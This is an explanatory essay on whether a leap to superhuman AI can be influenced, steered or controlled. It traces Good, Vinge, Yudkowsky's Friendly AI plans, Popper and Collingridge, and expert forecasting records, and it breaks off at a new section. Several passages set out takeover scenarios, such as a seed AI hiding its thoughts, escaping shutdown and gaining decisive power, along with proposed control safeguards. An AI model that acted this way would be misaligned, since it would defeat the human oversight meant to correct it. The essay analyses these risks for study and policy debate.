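# Can the arrival of superhuman AI be steered toward a good outcome, and can anyone claim to control it?

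## What does it mean to steer a technological discontinuity?

A technological discontinuity is a change so large and so fast that experience from before it is a poor guide to what follows. Most discussion of the idea concerns artificial intelligence, particularly superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The older name for a discontinuity caused by such machines is the Singularity. People who write about it disagree about whether it will happen, when it might happen, how much anyone could influence the outcome, and who should have that influence.

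### Good's explosion and Vinge's runaway

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic logic of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

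The better-known version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a term that now covers any rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would learn the method of control from the machine instead of working it out beforehand.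 Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument also depends on how hard each successive improvement is. Suppose the first machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The gaps are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never passes 24 months, however many generations follow. If instead the easy improvements run out and each generation takes a little longer than the last, machines still improve machines, but there is no explosion. Good's definition alone does not tell us which case is closer to reality.

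Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew a darker conclusion from the same logic in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that a NASA research center co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and called it "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought governments could not prevent the change, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

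Vinge still thought people could influence the outcome, writing that "we are the initiators" and that people are free to set initial conditions that make it less hostile. He compared this to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, but cautioned that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

This caution goes back at least to 1873. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter on rival definitions of the word, quotes an essay from that year by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on what he called singular points. A rock balanced on a mountainside is at one. An imperceptible push decides which valley it rolls into, which is why nobody can predict where it will go. Small actions at a singular point have enormous, unpredictable effects, so someone standing beside the rock has a great deal of power over it but may have no idea how to use that power well.

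The same chapter defines the Singularity as a radical break in history that is caused by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts at most perhaps a decade, and is unpredictable. If its outcomes were literally "practically impossible to foresee", we would have no reason to prefer one action now over another. The weaker wording, that past experience is a poor guide, leaves open whether we have such a reason, since a poor guide may still be better than none.

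### Influence, steering, control and guarantee

Vinge could deny control and still recommend a nudge because saying we can nudge an outcome is a weaker claim than saying we can control it. Separate words for claims of different strengths are useful, and a trip down a river can illustrate each one.

*Influence* is the ability to change how likely different outcomes are. A passenger in a raft who leans the right way in a rapid might cut the chance of capsizing from 30% to 25%. The passenger has not chosen where the raft goes and may never learn whether leaning helped. Influence can also make a bad outcome more likely, as when a passenger stands up at the wrong moment.

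*Steering* means deliberately using influence to move toward a chosen kind of outcome, and correcting course along the way. A river guide, for example, picks the left-hand channel and paddles against the current when it drags the raft to the right. The guide cannot stop the river or go back up it, and sometimes the raft capsizes despite the guide's efforts.

*Control* is the ability to choose an outcome, bring it about reliably and correct departures from it. Nobody in the raft has control, but the pilot of a motor launch on the same river does, as long as the engine is stronger than the current. The pilot can reach any landing on either bank, hold the boat still or turn round.

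A *guarantee* is a promise, made at the outset, that an outcome is certain. A tour company that guarantees arrival is promising it even if there are floods, the engine fails or the pilot suddenly falls ill, which even an excellent pilot could not honestly promise.

Probability helps distinguish influence, steering, control and guarantees. Influence requires only that acting changes the chance of a good outcome. Control requires that, for each outcome a person might choose, some course of action makes it very likely. A guarantee requires a probability of one. Steering sits between influence and control and is the hardest to quantify, because it depends on how quickly the person steering can notice and correct errors.

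Even if nobody can guarantee a good outcome, it does not follow that nobody can control AI, and a proof that control is impossible would not show that steering is impossible. A company may also have plainly influenced the course of AI without being able to steer it.

### Three questions that people run together

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that human choices barely alter it. Vinge came close to this view about *whether* the Singularity would happen, if it was possible, but he thought human choices could affect *how* it happened. So a person can believe that superintelligence is coming regardless and still think that choices made beforehand matter a great deal.

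Whether a particular group, such as a company, a government or a committee of scientists, can choose the outcome depends on that group's knowledge and power. Humanity as a whole might have plenty of influence even if no group within it has control, just as twelve passengers leaning in different directions affect a raft's course without any of them choosing it.

Whether that group has the right to choose is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision for others, as distinct from the skill to make it well. The guide may be the best on the river and still have no right to take passengers to a landing they never asked for. Rule by experts on the basis of their expertise, without public authorisation, is called technocracy, and its critics need not doubt that the experts are good at their work. An elected parliament, on the other hand, might have every right to decide about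 superintelligence and no idea how to carry out its decision.

Good's phrase about serving human beings involves a question of right as well as skill, because someone has to decide which human beings to serve and what serves them. An engineer who gives a machine that aim makes this decision, at least by default. The question of who has the right to decide remains even if control proves impossible, because a group that can only shift the odds still shifts them for everyone else. Its choices matter more if they may end in lock-in, a state of affairs that later people can no longer change.

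### Why speed matters

Steering normally works by correcting mistakes. The guide's first stroke is often slightly wrong, but this does little harm because the guide can see the error within seconds and make another stroke before the raft reaches the rocks. Societies have usually dealt with new machines similarly, by using them, finding out what goes wrong and changing the rules. This works only if people can notice a fault, understand it and agree on a remedy before the harm becomes permanent. In the example of the machines that design their successors, suppose developers need three months to find and repair a serious fault. They can manage this for the first three generations. After month 21, each new machine arrives before anyone has finished checking the last one, and all the remaining generations come within the following three months. By then, people can rely only on decisions they made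 before they had seen the machines in question.

Forecasts differ on how much time a discontinuity would leave. Vinge thought the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", after an event that surprised even the researchers who caused it. Transpolitica's chapter allows up to a decade, which is long enough for two or three national elections and many rounds of correction, but it concludes that it will probably be too late to act once superintelligent AI has emerged. People who expect the change to take hours have reason to put everything into preparation, while those who expect it to take ten years have reason to build institutions that can learn.

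### AI in late 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around twelve hours, though the margin of error on that time ran from about 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. AI also does a growing share of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before,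 with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, so only a handful of companies count as frontier labs, meaning those that build the most capable systems.

The measure in hours, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it, and a model fails half the time on tasks at its limit. The estimate of a doubled pace is even less precise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. The team's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies'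 models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central number.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, think this may well be the beginning of Good's explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, some company will have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives reason to doubt this. Naam compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Some of METR's own tests support the doubt. Its staff had models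 design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good's argument concerns a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, including deciding what is worth investigating, whereas for now AI speeds up a process that people still direct.

Even so, correction already has to happen quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment on November 5, a little under four months later. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling in about that time,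 according to Newsroom America's description of METR's original chart.

### Three positions

Some people think a small, careful group of experts could make sure that a sudden leap to superhuman AI turns out well. This was the aim of the Friendly AI programme of the early 2000s, which set out to design a superintelligence whose goals would stay good for humanity. Opponents reply that no such group could do this reliably, or that none has the right to try. The second objection is a concern about openness and public say, which the futurist Jamais Cascio took up in a 2007 talk. Others think people can influence the outcome, and perhaps steer toward a better one for part of the way, but that nobody can control it.

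## Why did some people think a small group could secure a good outcome?

The Friendly AI programme came out of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion.

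Yudkowsky argued for a small group because he thought that the first superintelligence would settle the future whoever built it, and that larger bodies could not act in time. His case did not depend on a high opinion of the group. He thought the builders would almost certainly make mistakes, so their design had to work despite those mistakes.

### The first machine

The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a single "seed" AI, a program built to improve itself. It might go from human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. It would then develop advanced technologies such as molecular manufacturing and have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Its builders could not avoid creating that power, but they could affect how the AI used it.

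Part of the reason was deliberate pessimism. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income plays safe by assuming half the expected traffic, but the engineer plays safe by assuming ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer and assume a sudden takeoff, a machine that could hide its thoughts, and no chance to shut it down. A design that worked under those assumptions should also work in milder conditions. He also believed that a sudden takeoff was the most likely case, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

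He then compared possible responses. He rejected regulation because legislators would probably choose rules that sound reassuring, such as unbreakable laws for robots, and because no court could check whether a project had really made its AI friendly. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it might do harm by forcing its ideas on the others. He rejected relinquishment, an agreement not to develop AI at all, because humanity lacks the unity to make one. Even if most countries banned AI, growing computing power would bring the technology within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who disagreed first try a test case, such as getting the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons.

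He recommended "selective support", which means speeding up the technology you prefer. This can start working without any minimum level of political power, and the institute was already doing it.

### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky (2006) stated the argument more generally in a draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. When announcing the chapter, Yudkowsky called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 text.

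The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy works if most people cooperate and can contain the rest. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

Which of these can work depends on how much a single AI can do, which nobody gets to choose. If a harmful AI can do only limited damage, it is enough for most AIs to be friendly. As with most other technologies, researchers copy each other's successes and the law punishes careless builders. But the first AI to cross some threshold of ability may decide everything that follows. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect and gave the example of humans, who ended up with all the technology although chimpanzees were only slightly behind in evolutionary terms. In that case, a majority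 of careful projects offers no protection, because a careless one may finish first, but a single careful project is enough if it wins. He also described a hopeless case, in which any harmful AI can cause a catastrophe that even a friendly superintelligence cannot prevent. Humanity would then risk catastrophe with each new AI it built.

Yudkowsky favoured preparing for the first-mover case. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics, and that strategies requiring most people's cooperation can take decades. He also argued that researchers who prepare for a sudden jump can switch to helping everyone else build friendly AIs if AI develops slowly, while those who prepare for slow development lose everything if the jump comes. This second argument is a good one for technical research, which is useful either way, but a weaker one for keeping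 methods secret or racing rivals, which could leave a slowly changing world worse off.

### Five premises

Yudkowsky did not set out his case as a list, but for a small group to secure a good outcome in this way, five things have to be true:

1. The first superintelligence gains a decisive lead over everyone else.
2. Its builders can fix its goals beforehand.
3. They know which goals to give it.
4. They get there before any careless project does.
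5. Nothing later undoes the result.

If all five hold for a group, it has something close to control, although the machine, not the group, would correct later departures from the chosen outcome. Even then, the outcome is not guaranteed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "the risk cannot be eliminated" and that people could only make sure no other strategy would do better.

### How big a lead?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first premise its standard name, *decisive strategic advantage*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is big enough for it to dominate the world completely. According to Bostrom, whether the leading project gets it depends mainly on how far behind the next project is and how fast AI is improving.

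A six-month lead could give a project a small advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader and the runner-up improve at the same rate. If ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

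A superintelligence would also have to turn its ability into power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to the Norman Conquest of England. The Normans started from a small base, then reorganised landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks. But they could occupy land and hold office themselves, whereas a superintelligence would first need some way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky imagined one solving protein folding, ordering custom proteins from laboratories, and having the beginnings of nanotechnology in about a week, though he said he was speculating.

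The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first premise in a long debate that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book. Hanson expected AI to improve as other industries do, with many teams trading and copying pieces of each other's work, so that no single team would get far ahead. A reader commenting on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, suggested that the two may have had different periods in mind. If enough time separates the first software copies of human minds from superintelligence, one group might dominate after superintelligence even if none did in the years after the first copies.

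No frontier lab dominates the field in late 2026, which fits Hanson's expectation so far. This does not refute the premise that weekly doublings would turn a short lead into a decisive one, because the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is still far below that rate.

### Planning for error

Giving a machine a goal is harder than stating the goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI rewarded during training for making people smile. It may end up with a goal it can satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

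Yudkowsky's 2001 plan divided the problem into content (which decisions are friendly), acquisition (how the AI learns this) and structure (what makes it want to learn). Structure had to come first because he thought that "programmer error is nearly certain", but a machine that wanted to find its makers' errors could help to correct them. One suggested safeguard was a counter that tracked how many improvements the AI made to itself without supervision. Past 50,000, the AI would stop pursuing further growth and call its programmers. If it somehow reached 51,000, it would suspend itself until they arrived. The counter would work only if the AI still wanted to obey it, and Yudkowsky recognised that an AI able to understand why it should slow down was probably designed well enough not to need the rule. The plan did not depend on restraining a hostile superintelligence by force, which he assumed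 to be impossible.

Yudkowsky worried about mistakes in the builders' thinking as well as the machine's. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that hardly anyone would want to destroy the world, so the worry is that someone will do it by mistake. In the companion chapter on AI, he wrote that the greatest danger by far was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI. Researchers who wrongly believe they can build a friendly AI may go ahead and build one that isn't, whereas knowing they can't would not in itself make them dangerous. He wanted AI builders to work like civil engineers, who cannot predict how every possible bridge will behave but can choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. But the team has to judge whether its own understanding is good enough, and overconfidence affects that judgement.

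### Whose wishes?

In 2001, Yudkowsky answered the question "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" with "Absolutely nobody!" His 2004 essay tried to turn that answer into a design. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

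Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Strength and consistency would count as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. If the AI could not work out a clear answer, it was supposed to fail "visibly and safely" instead of guessing.

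The first version needed only to be good enough to find out from humanity what should replace it. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky explained that the collective volition would decide what happened to the AI's own code, and was "not an external thing" for an independent AI to satisfy. It could choose to have no Friendly AI at all.

To check his own motives, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong, and he resolved to follow whatever advice he would give them. He would not want them to write their present beliefs into the machine, so he should not write in his own. He considered programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. They could stop the process but not adjust the result to their taste. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the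 predicted outcome and only approve or reject it. After a rejection they could try another method, but he suggested a limit of about three attempts, because a team that tries enough methods will eventually find one that gives the result it already wanted.

This is a serious attempt at fairness, and more modest than critics of the programme sometimes admit, but it still leaves the programmers with a lot of power. Yudkowsky admitted that the choice of starting method could make a huge difference and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also accepted that if most people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be selfish, the majority might vote to exclude everyone else. The programmers could prevent this only by adding their own protections, which he thought would amount to taking over the world. Giving themselves no extra votes doesn't answer the charge of technocracy,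 since nobody authorised them to set up the vote.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two further problems: the procedure would be extremely hard to program, and human values may not converge. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that the theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", but objected that it discounted politics before the Singularity. This objection is practical as well as moral, because governments and rival companies would have to let the small group start its machine.

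Yudkowsky said the essay was out of date two days after he wrote it. He had confused a method for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world, and he warned that he might drop the idea in 2005. The third premise was therefore still a research proposal in 2004.

### Winning the race, and keeping the win

Nelson (2008) described two levels of intelligence that matter. At one, an AI can destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals. At the other, an AI can steer the future so that no AI ever does. If an unfriendly AI reaches the first level before a friendly AI reaches the second, everyone dies. Preventing every later disaster is presumably harder than causing one, so a careful project may need more than a slight lead over a careless one.

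In 2001, Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about the race. He predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work, so taking care would slow a project down only a little. But he expected the problem to get worse with time, because more computing power makes AI easier to build without making friendliness any easier. With enough computing power, crude methods such as artificial evolution would work, and careless projects would have the advantage. He thought humanity might then survive ten competing first-rank projects, but not a hundred.

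Competition also changes how the careful project behaves, because arms races encourage builders to skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning, according to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI developments could rupture the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Governments may also intervene, since one that believes in decisive leads has a strong reason to seize or sabotage a project that is about to gain one. The first and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the more obvious it becomes that the winner will take everything, the less likely others are to leave a small group alone to win.

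The fifth premise requires a kind of lock-in, in which the friendly superintelligence stops anyone from building a harmful one later and keeps its own goals while rewriting itself many times. Extrapolated volition was meant to make this less rigid, because the system could be replaced if that was what humanity wished. But a machine with bad goals and a decisive lead would be just as permanent, and would have no reason to allow a replacement.

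### Five chances of 80%

Yudkowsky wrote that to win "you need to win on every critical stage of the problem", so a person could be fairly confident of each stage and still expect the plan to fail. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole plan to reach 80%, each premise would have to be about 96% likely.

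The result changes a good deal if people can repair failures. If they catch and repair half the failures at each step, a step with an 80% chance of success would have a 90% chance.

| Chance of each step | All five, no repairs | Half of failures repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| 90% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 88% | 98% |

In the top row, repairing nine failures in ten does more good than raising every step from 80% to 95% with no repairs. A group that had to choose between making better plans and keeping the ability to correct them would often do better to keep that ability. But the Friendly AI scenario leaves little room for correction. The sudden jump that lets a small group settle everything also removes the time to fix its mistakes, and a bad result would be as permanent as a good one.

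The percentages are invented, and 33% is the chance that this plan works as described, not the chance of a good future. If the first premise is false, for instance, no small group can settle the outcome, but people might still reach a good one by sharing power and correcting mistakes as they go. The same arithmetic applies to arguments for disaster. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for catastrophe into six premises, and small doubts about each should combine into a large doubt about the conclusion.

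### What became of the idea

Some people who shared the institute's concern disagreed with its strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors on where to give, told Yudkowsky that he had often agreed with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, that MIRI's strategy was bad. Karnofsky added that he did not really know what the institute was doing or why.

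Yudkowsky himself eventually lost confidence in the plan, and by 2022 he was writing publicly that he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone even if its builders were careful, because developers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose its goals. They call for an international halt to work on superintelligence, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips.

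The two authors still think that the first superintelligence would decide everything, but they reject the second premise, that its builders can fix its goals beforehand. Without that premise, it makes no difference who wins the race. One of them, who argued in 2001 that humanity lacked the unity to relinquish AI, has therefore come to ask for a halt that is very close to relinquishment. Some of his old objections have weakened, because training the strongest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and governments can find those much more easily than a hacker in a basement. But the halt has to hold until someone works out how to set a superintelligence's goals, and cheaper training methods would make it harder to enforce each year.

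Meanwhile, companies took up a version of the idea that Yudkowsky was giving up. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work, which recalls Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to control it. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The four years would have run until July 2027, so the goal never got a full test.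 The group's hold on its own resources failed first, and none of the five premises mentions that condition.

Sutskever's next venture seemed designed to avoid that problem. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company announced that a safe superintelligence would be its first and only product, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. It raised billions of dollars with a very small staff. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and by that November the company had released nothing. In an interview that month, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see what it was dealing with.

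## Can experts foresee enough to steer?

To fix a superintelligence's goals in advance, its builders have to know how it will behave in situations nobody has met, in a world that new discoveries may have changed. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that experts cannot have some of this knowledge, however clever or careful they are.

### Predicting discoveries

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, his name for the idea that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he had worked out by 1935 why this was a poor method, but only later claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The preface gives the refutation in five steps:

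1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Suppose a committee in 1900 had tried to predict the physics of 1930. To describe quantum mechanics correctly, its members would have had to work out the theory themselves, and physicists would then have had it in 1900. Popper applied this reasoning to anyone or anything that tries to predict its own future results, explicitly including calculating machines. A teacher can predict what a pupil will learn next term because the teacher already knows it, but nobody already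 knows what humanity as a whole will learn.

The third step sounds broader than what Popper meant. He accepted that an economist, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions and so test a theory. He ruled out only the prediction of developments that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. People can also judge that a discovery is likely without knowing what it will be, as a drug company does when it expects one in ten of its candidates to work but cannot say which. According to Mises Wire, some defenders of Marx, whom Popper counted as a historicist, similarly object that Marx pointed to tendencies that are not inevitable, so an argument against unconditional prophecy does not apply to him. Popper's argument also does not rule out Good's intelligence explosion if we read it as a conditional claim about what follows once machines design better machines than people can.

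Popper was warier of trends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished immutable laws from contingent trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He wrote that watching one caterpillar very carefully will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Someone who has watched many caterpillars can predict it, but we have no earlier cases of a civilisation building a superintelligence to learn from.

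So experts cannot know enough detail to guarantee a good outcome. They can still estimate probabilities and make conditional predictions, which may be enough to influence the outcome and perhaps to steer it.

### Too early, then too late

The British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage that Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

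Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how manufacturers designed cars and how drivers used them, but nobody could have predicted what millions of cars would do to the air. By the time the pollution came, cities, jobs and habits depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that established technologies are hard to control because of politics as well as cost, since groups form with an interest in keeping them and obstruct control.

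Most technologies go through a period when some of their harm is visible and change is still practical. A discontinuity can remove that period. Suppose a technology's harms take five years to show, governments take three more to agree on a remedy, and the technology becomes too entrenched to alter after twenty years. Governments then have twelve years to spare. If entrenchment takes only four years and the other times stay the same, the remedy comes four years too late. Faster change may also reveal the harms sooner, but even if they show after one year, a remedy that still takes three years to agree on arrives exactly at the deadline.

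Early experience is also less useful for AI than it was for cars. Smog came from more of the same kind of machine that people were already driving in 1908, but a superintelligence may differ in important ways from the systems researchers studied beforehand. Late changes may also be impossible, rather than just expensive as they were for cars.

On the other hand, people know more about the dangers of AI than anyone knew about those of the car in 1908. Good and Vinge described the main worry decades in advance. But engineers can't work out from a general warning which design to change, and they tend to learn that late. Collingridge thought people could influence the course of technology but mostly had to make their choices at a bad time.

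### The forecasting record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence of how well experts predict AI in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts in subjects related to threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and argued with each other over four stages. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

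By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
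| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI all four times, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. The four errors are probably related, since a single wrong belief about how fast language models would improve could explain most of them.

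The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was sixty times the actual amount. Raising expectations for every technology because of the AI results would have made these forecasts worse.

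Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Both rules fail at a discontinuity, so their success here doesn't make them a safe guide to one.

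The tournament was even less help with the long term. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Short-term results can't settle who is right either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. A government would therefore have no way to pick advisers with a proven ability to foresee superintelligence.

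The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026, for a demanding version of artificial general intelligence. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

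The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. Both forecasts could come true, since being better at AI research is a much narrower condition than being better at every desk job, but informed people are still planning for dates about thirty years apart.

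One of the panel's forecasts looked too low almost immediately. At the start of the survey, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

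The panel has also raised its estimate of AI's importance. In 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to rank by 2040 as a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Nine months later, they most often expected it to matter as much as electricity. Experts gave an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge made in 1993.

Since 2022, forecasters' known errors about AI have mostly been to expect less progress than occurred, and to expect it later. But the AI questions with known answers are about test scores. Escaping Collingridge's dilemma requires predicting how the technology will affect people, and nobody has yet scored these forecasters on that.

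### Measuring the present

People who cannot see far ahead may still be able to steer if they understand the current situation, but with AI that is harder than it sounds.

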